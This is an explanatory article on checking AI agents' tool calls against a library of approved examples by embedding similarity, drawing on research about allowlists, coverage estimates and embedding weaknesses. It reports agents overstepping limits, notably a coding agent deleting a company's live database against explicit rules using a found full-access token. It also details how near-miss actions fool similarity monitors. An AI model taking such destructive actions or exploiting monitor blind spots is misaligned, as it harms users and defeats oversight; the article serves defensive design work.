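# Checking an AI agent's actions against a library of approved examples before they run

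## What the check does, step by step

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on someone's behalf. It can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Before each action runs, a separate component, the check, compares it with a library, which is a searchable collection of actions that someone with authority has marked as permitted. In the strict design, the library holds only permitted actions, and a new action runs only if it is close enough to one of them. The check holds every other action until a person decides whether to allow it.

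### Between proposal and execution

To issue a refund or delete a file, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and runs the function. The check happens after the model writes the tool call and before the software runs the function.

Developers already use the gap between a model's tool call and its execution for human approval. OpenAI's guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support agent with an order-cancelling tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of cancelling the order. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the run continues from where it stopped. Every cancellation in that example waits for a person, whereas a library of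 approved examples is meant to spare people from reviewing the routine ones.

The check is a guardrail in the broad sense of the term. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on which agent actions such controls actually check, uses the term narrowly, for tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. OpenAI also includes automatic checks on tool calls, such as this one. In OpenAI's software, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer, so both can miss a tool call in the middle. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For security work, it adds that the system should fail closed, which means that nothing runs if the review times out or breaks down. In the strict design, a library search that crashes must likewise count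 as no match.

### A refund, followed through

For example, a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent proposes a refund of 40 dollars to the original card. The refund is a proposed action until the money moves.

The check first puts the refund into a standard form, so that it can be compared with approved examples in the same form. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that vets agent actions and writes each one as a list of seven fields, four of which matter for the verdict: the type of action, the tool, the content exactly as it will run, and the parameters. Here the type is a payment, the tool is the shop's refund function, the content is the request to the payment system, and the parameters give the amount, the destination and the order. The agent's own description of the action is one of the other three fields. Leaving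 it out of the verdict seems wise, since a mistaken or hijacked agent could describe a bad refund in reassuring words. A good standard form would also drop details that vary without affecting the verdict, such as the order number, and add facts from the shop's records, such as what the customer paid.

Software then turns the standard form into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a trained model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. The library stores one embedding for each approved example, and the usual way to compare two of them, u and v, is cosine similarity:

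cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

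Agent security researchers already use this measure, though cautiously. *SIEVE* (2025), a defence against instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads, computes the cosine similarity between the user's request and the agent's justification for an action. The paper treats the score as a test of relevance that takes little compute but is not sufficient evidence of authorization. It combines the score with other signals, including a language model's assessment of whether the task needs the action. The strict design instead compares a proposed action with an approved one, and it decides by the score alone.

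The check finds the closest approved example with a nearest-neighbour search, which returns the stored embeddings most similar to the new one. With a few thousand examples, a computer can compare the new embedding with every stored one. Very large collections usually use an index, which is faster but has a small risk of missing the nearest example.

What remains is the decision. Write a for the proposed action, L for the library, E for the function that computes embeddings, and θ for the threshold, the similarity at or above which the check declares a match:

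s(a) = the largest value of cos(E(a), E(e)) over all examples e in L

If s(a) ≥ θ, run a. If s(a) < θ, ask a person.

Suppose the library contains a refund of 35 dollars to the original card for damaged goods, and that it scores 0.94 against the new proposal. With a threshold of 0.90 the check declares a match and the customer gets the money. Had the agent offered a year's free shipping instead, the best score might have been 0.71, and the offer would have gone to a member of staff. (These scores are invented, and choosing a real threshold is a problem in its own right.)

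Because the formula takes the largest similarity, an action can run if it is similar enough to any one approved example. Adding an example can therefore widen what the agent may do but never narrow it. A careless approval allows every action similar enough to it, and adding sensible examples nearby can't undo this because the library records only permitted actions. The remedies are to delete the careless example or raise the threshold.

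The check can make two kinds of error. A false allow is an action that should have been stopped but ran. For example, a refund of 40 dollars to a stranger's card differs from the approved refund in only one field, so it may well score above the threshold. A false hold is an acceptable action that the check stops or sends to a person, perhaps because the customer's problem was unusual and nobody had approved anything like it. The rate of false holds depends largely on coverage, the share of acceptable actions that the library can match.

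### Permitting known good actions and blocking known bad ones

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe how coding agents that work in a terminal usually combine an allowlist of what may run with a denylist (or blocklist) of what may not. The check first rejects anything that matches the denylist, then allows anything that matches the allowlist. Everything else goes to the user or, in some products, to a language model. The strict design has no denylist. It compares each action with the allowlist by similarity instead of fixed text patterns, and still asks a person about anything that doesn't match.

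A blocklist on its own lets an action run if nobody thought to list it. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 real blocklists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them failed to fully block the operations they targeted, because other commands could do the same thing. With an allowlist, an unlisted action waits until someone reviews it. For agents that can move money or destroy data, an unnecessary delay is usually better than letting a harmful action run.

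Matching by similarity loses some of this advantage. An exact allowlist admits only what its author wrote down, but a library with a threshold also admits any action the embedding model places close enough to an approved example. Suppose the refund agent refunds the lamp, then proposes the same refund again an hour later. A blocklist that has no rule against duplicates would let it through. So would the library, unless the standard form records that the shop has already paid, because the second refund otherwise looks exactly like the first.

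A match can also stop an action instead of allowing it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes approval policies that scan an agent's code for listed tools and pause for a person's approval when they find one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, draw a related distinction between default-open products, such as the coding assistant Aider, which provides no sandbox, and default-closed ones, such as OpenAI's Codex, with its network-isolated container. They consider default-open products prone to incidents and default-closed ones safe but obstructive. The strict design is default-closed, and its practical value depends on whether the library can make it less obstructive.

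Agents also search stored cases for help with their work, using an old technique called case-based reasoning. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes it as retrieving similar cases, reusing their solutions, revising them to fit, and retaining the new experience. The agent can use a retrieved case as guidance and still do something else. The check instead uses the search result to decide whether the action runs, and the agent never needs to see the library. A shop could use both, with old tickets to help the agent work out what to offer and a library to determine whether the offer can go out without anyone seeing it first.

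When a person or a program reviews the logs afterward, it is too late to stop actions that nobody can undo. Some errors also leave no trace in the logs, according to Althoubi (2026) in *Look Before You Leap*. When an agent specified its edits by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edits corrupted 99.1% of files without raising any error. Althoubi proposes a verifier that inspects the action and the state of the system beforehand, then admits or refuses the action. On 9,930 shell commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. That speed is encouraging, but the verifier tests only whether a command is well formed, so it would admit a well-formed command to delete a database.

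### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting stored data at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but that data belonged to the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars. Crane said the agent did this even though he had given it explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, which is a fair argument for putting the control outside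 the agent.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab does not name the customer, but Tom's Hardware connects the incident to PocketOS. Abdelwahab reproduces the command, a web request sent from the command line to delete one storage volume, using an access token that the agent had found on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered narrower ones. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but immediately erased those deleted through its programming interface. It later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface.

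The check could have stopped this only if it had seen the command. The agent sent a raw web request from a shell rather than using a tool with "delete" in its name, and so bypassed the protections in Railway's dashboard. A check attached only to a set of official Railway tools would have missed the request too, so the check would have had to be on the shell or at Railway's end.

The check would also have needed to put each command into a standard form that picks out the operation and the target. A harmless status query to Railway can share its address, its token and most of its characters with the deletion, so if the check had embedded the raw text, a library full of such queries might have produced a high score. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it was live. If someone had earlier approved the deletion of staging volumes, which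 is plausible for an agent that works in staging, the check would have had to look up which environment the volume belonged to. With these measures, and no approved deletion of live data in the library, the request would have gone to a person, who would still have had to read it and refuse.

A narrower token or a delayed deletion would have been a much simpler way to limit the damage. But these safeguards have to be in place at each service before the agent reaches it, and agents reach many services. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

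### The evidence so far

Researchers have done little to test the strict design as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from systems that share some of its parts.

In the closest test of letting a match decide alone, Yang reused the verdict of the most similar stored action for 98 actions whose acceptability depended on intent. The reused verdicts were right about 58% of the time, roughly what always guessing the more common verdict would achieve. Raising the required similarity did not help, and the verdicts were not 95% reliable at any level. The errors came from pairs such as reading a password store to repair a program and reading it to steal the contents, where the two commands can be identical. Yang's store differed from the strict design because it held a model's verdicts, both allow and block, and the test actions were unusually hard. But a library of only permitted actions would have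 the same problem, because the closest match to a harmful action would be its harmless counterpart, and the check would let the harmful action run.

*AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the risk of agent actions, has the most similar architecture. It embeds each action, searches a memory using a similarity threshold, and distinguishes exact matches, near matches and no match. A person or a model scores new actions. But the memory stores risk scores, so an action that matches exactly can still go to a person because its stored score is high.

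*AgentBouncer* (2026), which controls what coding agents may access on a computer, includes a cache that reuses a language model's earlier decision when the same access request comes up again, without comparing requests for similarity. It reuses decisions only within a single run, because another task might call for different access and a different degree of trust. The strict design relies on the stronger assumption that an approval holds from one task to the next.

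In other systems, a language model called a model judge decides whether a proposed action is acceptable. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, studied models that decide refund and claim requests after being shown three similar past cases, which influence the verdict but don't determine it. *SHE* (2026) keeps a safety memory that pairs allowed cases with blocked ones, so it also records refusals, which a library of permitted actions leaves out.

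*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) addresses when to involve a person, using a trained model to sort each proposed tool call into "execute", "ask" or "refuse". A call is sorted into "ask" when, for example, the action is irreversible and has a large effect, whether or not anything similar has happened before. One of the paper's prompts also forbids using memory to overturn a refusal. In the strict design, by contrast, only a remembered approval lets an action run without a person.

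## What counts as an approved example, and how many are needed

Because the strict design runs nothing without an earlier approval, its safety and usefulness depend on what people put in the library. Storing only the tool call is not enough. "Refund 35 dollars to the original card" leaves out why the shop agreed to pay, so a later reader couldn't tell whether the approval covered broken lamps, late deliveries or complaints of any kind.

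### What a record must hold

A fuller record of the lamp refund might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | The shop's refund function, version 12 |
| Arguments | 35 dollars, original card; any order number |
| Purpose | Compensation for goods that arrived damaged |
| Conditions | Customer has paid; delivery within the last 30 days; no earlier refund |
| Approver | Head of customer service |
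| Approved on | 3 March |
| Expires on | 3 September, or when the refund function changes |

The approver has to say which arguments matter, because one example isn't enough to tell whether the 35 dollars is a maximum, a typical amount or just the amount for that order.

Purpose is harder to record. The identical commands in Yang's test differ only in purpose, so the purpose field needs a more reliable source than the agent's own account, such as the customer's ticket or the task a person set, although customers may lie even in tickets.

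A similarity score is a poor test of a date or a payment status. Software should remove expired records before the search and compare the conditions exactly. Exact comparison goes slightly beyond the strict design, in which the decision depends only on the score.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a simpler record that is already in use. A rule contains a command pattern, a decision, and optionally a justification and lists of commands that should and should not match. In the documented example, the decision is to ask the user before viewing a proposed code change on GitHub. The example has no approver or expiry date.

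### Where examples come from

Experts can write examples before the agent starts work, including examples of rare actions that a log might not contain for years. The weakness of this method is that the experts work from policy documents and imagination. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured a related error in prohibitions. One author and three language models turned explicit restrictions in five public access policies, such as "only X may do Y", into formal prohibitions. Between 50% and 70% of these prohibitions blocked something that the policy allowed, usually because the writer had missed another rule elsewhere in the policy. Without further checks, the prohibitions would have withheld between 16% and 78% of everything the policies granted. Approved examples carry the opposite risk, since someone who reads only the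 refund section may approve a payment that the fraud section forbids.

People may also be better at judging concrete actions than at writing policies in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

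Logs of supervised runs contain real actions in realistic proportions, but an action that ran without complaint was not necessarily permitted. Researchers who study access control, the rules on who may use which files and systems, met this problem long before AI agents. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, point out that a log gives only a lower bound on what people may do, and that it can include uses of permissions that nobody should have granted. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, observes that employees promptly report requests that the system wrongly refuses, whereas wrong permissions are much harder to detect. A logged action should therefore remain a candidate example until someone with authority has approved it.

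Past human approvals record actual decisions, and some agents reuse them. Codex, for example, lets a user who approves a command save that approval for later sessions. But a person who approves a command may mean only that it can run once, and may rely on facts that the record omits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 participants what personal data an assistant could share in a range of imagined situations. Participants often allowed too much or too little, but their preferences were fairly consistent within a context and resembled those of other participants. Without any history for a person, a model predicted their decisions with 66.9% accuracy, and history from one to four queries improved this by 10.8%. The final system was 85.1% accurate. This is good evidence that a few past decisions help to predict later ones, at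 least for data sharing. It is weaker evidence for reusing approvals without review, because about one prediction in seven was wrong and some of the correct ones reproduced a participant's mistake.

Staff can also correct the library by adding an example after a false hold and deleting or narrowing one after a false allow. They will hear mostly about false holds, for the reason Cotrini Jimenez gives, so corrections that follow complaints will tend to widen the library over time unless someone also audits a sample of the actions that ran.

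### Storing forbidden near neighbours

A two-sided library also stores actions that people have refused, especially ones that closely resemble permitted actions. Write s⁺(a) for the proposed action's highest similarity to any approved example and s⁻(a) for its highest similarity to any forbidden one. A simple version of the check would then be:

Run a only if s⁺(a) ≥ θ and s⁺(a) > s⁻(a). Otherwise, ask a person.

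Suppose a refund to a stranger's card scores 0.93 against the approved lamp refund (these scores are also invented). If the threshold is 0.90 and the library contains only permitted actions, the refund goes through. If the library also contains a refused refund to a card that wasn't used for the order, and the new refund scores 0.97 against it, the check refers the new refund to a person. Staff can therefore add refused examples to narrow what the agent may do without raising the threshold for every other action. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) makes a similar case for negative rules, which help to state exceptions to general rules and keep a policy concise.

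Forbidden examples can also block legitimate actions. The refused refund, for instance, may stop a payment to a customer whose old card has expired, though this design would delay the payment rather than finally refuse it. Storing both approved and forbidden examples doesn't help with Yang's identical commands unless the records also include each command's purpose.

A stored non-match is not always a forbidden action. In OpenAI's example, the non-match is a command that displays the same code change as the matching command but has its words in a different order. It shows where the pattern stops applying, not whether the command is harmful.

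*SHE* is a safety layer around an agent that revises itself after failures. Each entry in its safety memory contains both allowed and blocked cases, describes the boundary between them, and records the runs they came from, a confidence level and a status. The system adds an entry only if a failure remains after two rounds of repairs or comes back later.

SHE used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents, to revise the safety layer, then tested the result on 185 others, both without an attack and under five types of attack. To isolate the memory's contribution, it then restored the original memory, which had a single entry, and left everything else as revised.

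| Version of SHE | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 25.7% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| After revision | 19.8% | 5.5% | 47.6% |
| After revision, with the original memory | 26.4% | 7.7% | 40.7% |

Restoring the original memory worsened all three measures more than restoring the original system prompt, rules or tool policy did. This result is promising for stored cases, but modest. The difference in unsafe behaviour was about a dozen of the 185 tasks, each run once per condition, and the same model, GPT-5.5, proposed the revisions and judged the outcomes. The agent also reads the memory as advice, whereas the check would stop an action regardless of the agent's judgment. The experiment didn't test a memory of allowed cases alone, so it can't show that the pairing produced the gain.

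### Learning templates of normal tool use

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns only from records of an agent's normal runs. One of its test agents takes a patient's symptoms, looks up suitable clinic departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis works out the order in which the agent calls its tools, and treats tools as equivalent if their positions are interchangeable. It cuts each run into short units, such as a symptom lookup followed by a referral to orthopaedics. A language model writes a condition for each unit and merges similar ones, so that knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for an orthopaedic referral. A new run fails if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a language model finds that a unit's details don't meet its condition.

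The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles company purchases. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The rest follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as referring a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Its published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies.

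In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of actions, whichever of five language models it used. It caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 runs with the wrong content, depending on the model. A refund to a stranger's card would be an error of this second kind.

Unlike the strict design, TraceAegis examines recorded runs, uses a language model for part of the comparison and doesn't hold actions for approval. Both agents in its tests followed fixed workflows, so their normal behaviour was unusually easy to cover with examples.

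### How many examples are enough

No single number will do, because the answer depends on how varied the agent's work is. A log can give an estimate. Sort n logged actions into kinds, such as "refund to the original card for damaged goods", and let N₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is:

share of future actions of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

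If 120 kinds of action appear exactly once among 1,000 logged actions, about 12% of future actions will be of an unseen kind. If one logged action is removed at random, there is a 12% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 999, because 120 of the 1,000 actions are the only ones of their kind. The agent's next action is compared with 1,000 logged actions instead of 999, so its chance of being an unseen kind is nearly the same.

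If the shop approved every kind of action in this log and the check compared each action only with examples of the same kind, about one action in eight would go to a person. Some of those actions should be stopped, so the rate of false holds is not exactly one in eight.

A cautious team might add a kind of action to the library only if it has appeared in the log at least twice. Xu and Stoller's method for finding mistakes in logs has a similar effect, since it treats rarely used permissions as suspect. But many rare actions are legitimate. Let N₂ be the number of kinds that appear exactly twice in a log of n actions. The kinds seen once account for roughly 2N₂ / n of future actions, which is 10% if N₂ is 50 and n is 1,000. Leaving them out would raise the share of future actions without an example from 12% to about 22%.

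*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses the same count to estimate that the unseen share falls by about 2N₂ / n² with each further logged action. In this example that is 0.0001, so another 100 actions would bring the share down from 12% to about 11%. Halving the original 12% would take 600 actions at that rate, but the rate tends to fall as the log grows, so it would take more.

The estimate can be well off in a log of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most:

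1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 1,000 actions and 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is only that the true share is between 0% and 28%. With 100,000 actions, the bound shrinks to 1.6 points. It allows for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

Coverage also depends on how finely situations are divided into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied this reasoning to data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 kinds, and the share of situations with too few examples rose. Under a still finer division, about 95% of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The same choice arises in a library of approved examples, though sensor readings are very different from refunds. If "refund" is a single kind, coverage looks almost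 complete, because refunds to the customer's card and to a stranger's are counted together.

Good–Turing assumes that each action is an independent draw from one stable distribution. Agents often retry failed commands, so their actions aren't independent. If 200 of the 1,000 logged actions were repeats of one failed command, removing them would raise the estimate from 12% to 15% (120/800). The distribution also changes when the shop adds a tool, enters the holiday season or replaces the model behind the agent. An attacker's actions are chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random. Pal and colleagues recommend separate monitoring for changes after deployment.

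Detection can be much less accurate on new tasks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to distinguish attacked agent sessions from normal ones. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector given only details such as tool names and response lengths scored 0.898 when the training data included the same tasks, but 0.640 on new tasks. With the content of the calls, the scores were 0.992 and 0.891. Unlike a library of approved examples, these detectors learned from attacks as well as normal sessions and worked only after a session had ended. Still, testing a library on the tasks its examples came from will probably overstate how well it works on new ones.

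Most access logs are sparse. Cotrini Jimenez examined three, one from a Swiss university and two from Amazon, each containing less than 10% of all possible requests. On such logs, Xu and Stoller's approach recovered almost none of the permissions that people should have had. Some other programs granted more than 10% of the requests they should have refused. Cotrini Jimenez's program usually recovered over 80% of the correct permissions and made hardly any wrong grants, so sparse logs are usable with care.

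In his small invented example of over-granting, three quarters of an organisation's French employees have requested and received a permission, but no French technician has ever asked for it. A common scoring method scores the rule "all French employees" higher than the rule "all engineers", and so gives the technicians the permission without any evidence in the log. A loose threshold can cause the same problem in a library, by approving actions that no example covers because there are approved examples nearby.

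Holding back part of the log as a test won't expose this mistake, because logs contain few of the requests that a malicious user would make. The shop can use held-back actions to estimate coverage, but to estimate false allows, it has to write or collect actions that the check should stop.

### Keeping the library current

A record can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the circumstances that justified the approval can change, and so can the tool. If the shop changes its refund function so that a missing amount means the full price, an old record may describe a call that now does something else. Storing the tool's version lets software suspend the affected records until someone reviews them. Circumstances can also change during the period a log covers. Xu and Stoller's method assumes that background data, such as people's departments, stays the same throughout the log, though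 they outline an extension that would judge each entry by the data in effect at the time. Replacing the embedding model means recomputing every stored embedding and choosing the threshold again, because scores from different models aren't comparable.

Expiry dates force a review even when nobody has noticed a change. TraceAegis has no equivalent. Liu and colleagues assume that new data can add relations between tools but cannot invalidate old ones, so a workflow that a company has abandoned would still count as normal.

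Five hundred copies of the lamp refund cover no more actions than one copy does, because the check uses only the highest similarity. Duplicates also make a careless approval harder to withdraw, because deleting the original has no effect while a copy remains. Software should group near-identical records so that staff can review or withdraw them together.

Anyone who can edit the library can change what the agent is allowed to do, so edits need at least as much protection as the tools themselves. Edits also need testing. SHE accepted a revision only if it improved safety without reducing the number of completed tasks, and 5 of its 20 rounds produced a revision that passed. A shop could replay a fixed set of acceptable and unacceptable actions after every edit, and reverse any edit that lets an unacceptable action through.

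## When a proposed action counts as a match

Agents rarely propose an action identical to an approved example. A refund may be a few dollars larger, or a shell command may list its options in another order. The check therefore needs a rule for which differences matter. It can require identical text, compare the two actions field by field, or measure the similarity of their embeddings.

### Identical text, matching fields and similar embeddings

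Under an identical-text test, an action runs only if its standard form matches an approved example's character for character. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system that gives agents a long-term memory and guards their actions. The system stores its verdict on each combination of tool and arguments, so an identical call gets the same verdict in under five milliseconds. An identical-text test never matches 4,000 dollars to 40. It fails when the same text is harmless in one case and harmful in another, as with the identical commands in Yang's test. It also holds back every harmless variation on an approved example.

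Althoubi measured the effect of this strictness in a related task, in which software searches a file for the passage that an agent wants to replace. After small changes to the file, an exact search made the right replacement in 17.6% of trials. Ignoring differences in spacing raised this to 57.1%, and neither method changed the wrong passage. A fuzzy search, which accepts a sufficiently similar passage, succeeded in 97.7% of trials but silently changed the wrong passage in the other 2.3%. When an edit had several parts, each with less text to search for, the fuzzy search's error rate rose to 39.3%. Checking actions against a library involves much the same choice between missing good matches and accepting bad ones, although a match there grants permission instead of locating text.

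A field-by-field test compares actions by fields such as tool, amount and destination. It can require some fields to be equal and ignore others, such as the order number. *SIEVE* uses this kind of test before it considers similarity, but it compares calls with a plan for a single task rather than a library of approvals from many tasks. It builds the plan from the user's request, listing the expected tool calls and any argument values that the request or an earlier result determines. If the user asks for a transfer of 50 dollars, the plan fixes the amount at 50. A proposed call passes if it corresponds to exactly one expected call and all its arguments have the planned values. Otherwise, SIEVE assesses it further.

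The software must compare all of a proposed action's fields with one approved example at a time. Suppose the library contains a payment of 4,000 dollars to a supplier and a refund of 40 dollars to a customer. If the software matched the amount to one example and the recipient to the other, it would allow a payment of 4,000 dollars to the customer, which nobody has approved.

Field comparison works badly for text without fixed fields. An email, a database query or a shell script can express the same thing in many ways, and software can't always divide it into parts that match those of an approved example. The main reason to use similarity instead is that an embedding model accepts any text.

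### A worked example with word counts

A very simple kind of embedding shows what can go wrong. Give every distinct word its own position in a list, and record how many times the text contains that word. If no word occurs twice in either text, the cosine similarity of two texts with m and n words is:

number of shared words / √(m × n)

If the approved example is "refund 40 to original card", then "refund 4000 to original card" shares four of its five words and has a similarity of 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.80. The harmless paraphrase "return 40 to the card used for purchase" has eight words and shares only "40", "to" and "card", so its similarity is 3/√(5 × 8), or about 0.47.

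| Proposed action | Acceptable? | Identical text | Field by field | Word-count similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund 40 to original card | Yes | Match | Match | 1.00 |
| refund 4000 to original card | No | No match | No match (amount) | 0.80 |
| refund 40 to another card | No | No match | No match (destination) | 0.80 |
| return 40 to the card used for purchase | Yes | No match | Match | 0.47 |

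The field-by-field column assumes that software has translated both wordings into the same tool call. At a threshold of 0.80, the similarity test allows both bad refunds and holds the good paraphrase. Lowering the threshold to 0.47 would let all four actions run. Raising it to 0.81 would stop the bad refunds, but the paraphrase would still wait for a person.

A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on attacks against these caches, states that if an invalid question scores at least as high for similarity to a stored question as a valid one does, any threshold that admits the valid question also admits the invalid one.

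Staff can partly solve this by storing more wordings. Once the paraphrase is in the library, it scores 1.00 against its own record, and a threshold of 0.81 gives the right result for all four actions. But the library would need an example very close to every acceptable action, and as the threshold approaches 1, the test accepts little besides identical text.

Even a threshold of 1 fails when word order matters. "Move 40 from savings to checking" and "move 40 from checking to savings" contain the same words, so their word-count similarity is 1.

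This is a toy example. Modern embedding models account for word order and treat "refund" and "return" as related, so they would probably score the paraphrase well above 0.47. That helps the check only if they also score the bad refunds lower than the paraphrase.

### How embedding models handle small changes in meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a component of an agent system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The component caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them, which scored 0.9608, changed an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it. The 56 altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. These ranges overlap so much that a higher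 threshold would not have fixed the problem.

As in the toy example, the reason is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but often replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, and full restatements about 0.06. For the refunds above, the overlap is 0.67 for the wrong amount and 0.30 for the paraphrase.

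Changed quantities were among the worst cases, which matters when checking payments. In 84% of random pairs from one of Frias's two sets of instructions, and 93% from the other, a rewrite with a wrong quantity scored closer to its original than a faithful rewrite did to its own. Weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", were about as bad. The similarity score was only slightly worse than chance at telling negated rewrites from faithful ones.

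Frias then tested nine set-ups of seven embedding models on 80 pairs of texts designed to separate meaning from wording. Each result is the probability that a random pair of one kind scores higher than a random pair of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models distinguished close from distant wording almost perfectly, at 0.975 or above. When word overlap was held equal, results for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling outright reversals from paraphrases with equal overlap. Embeddings therefore carry some information about meaning, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it.

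Frias tried to repair the similarity test by combining it with word overlap. The combined test scored 0.750 on the data used to develop it, but 0.533 on instructions from a separate writing session, close to the chance score of 0.5. One annotator labelled all these test sets, which were small and contained only short instructions about software and medicine. The results show that similarity can fail badly as a safety test, but they don't measure how often it would fail for refunds or shell commands.

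*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and exactly 50% of the time for four-digit whole numbers. The best result by any model on any number format was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8.

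That task is harder than the refund check because the model must represent which number satisfies a condition, while the check only needs it to score 40 and 4,000 as different enough. In a more relevant experiment, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that were identical except for a number from 1 to 1,000. With one of the stronger models, sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, higher than those between the same numbers alone. Neighbouring amounts ought to score close together, so this doesn't prove that 40 and 4,000 would. But it does suggest that an amount can have little effect on the score when it sits in a long description, and ordinary software can compare two amounts exactly.

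**Negation and swapped roles.** Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, started from pairs of paraphrases and used formal rules to change the meaning of one sentence, for example from "the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake". They then counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase did, across 29 models:

| Change to the sentence | Altered version at least as close as the paraphrase |
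|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| A detail removed | 10.3% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

Tool calls seldom contain the word "not", but they have equivalents. For instance, many commands have a dry-run option, which shows what a deletion would remove without removing it. Without that option, the same command carries out the deletion. Roles could also be swapped in a transfer between two accounts, so that the source becomes the destination.

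Li and colleagues also found that models did much better when the paraphrases used nearly the same words as the originals. The best model scored 0.97 on a combined measure of accuracy for those pairs, compared with 0.80 for the best model on freely worded ones. This is a good reason to use the standard form. If software writes every refund the same way, acceptable refunds will differ less in wording, and altered ones will lose much of their advantage.

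*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages and found that negation was the easiest change to detect. This differs from the earlier result, probably because of the design. The models compared a sentence in another language with its English original and with a slightly altered English version, so word overlap gave the altered version no advantage. Swapped roles and opposites were still harder to detect, and no model got everything right. Accuracy also fell by about 15% when the models compared paragraphs with one altered sentence instead of single sentences. A long script with one dangerous line could therefore score very close to an approved script, which is a reason to check its commands separately.

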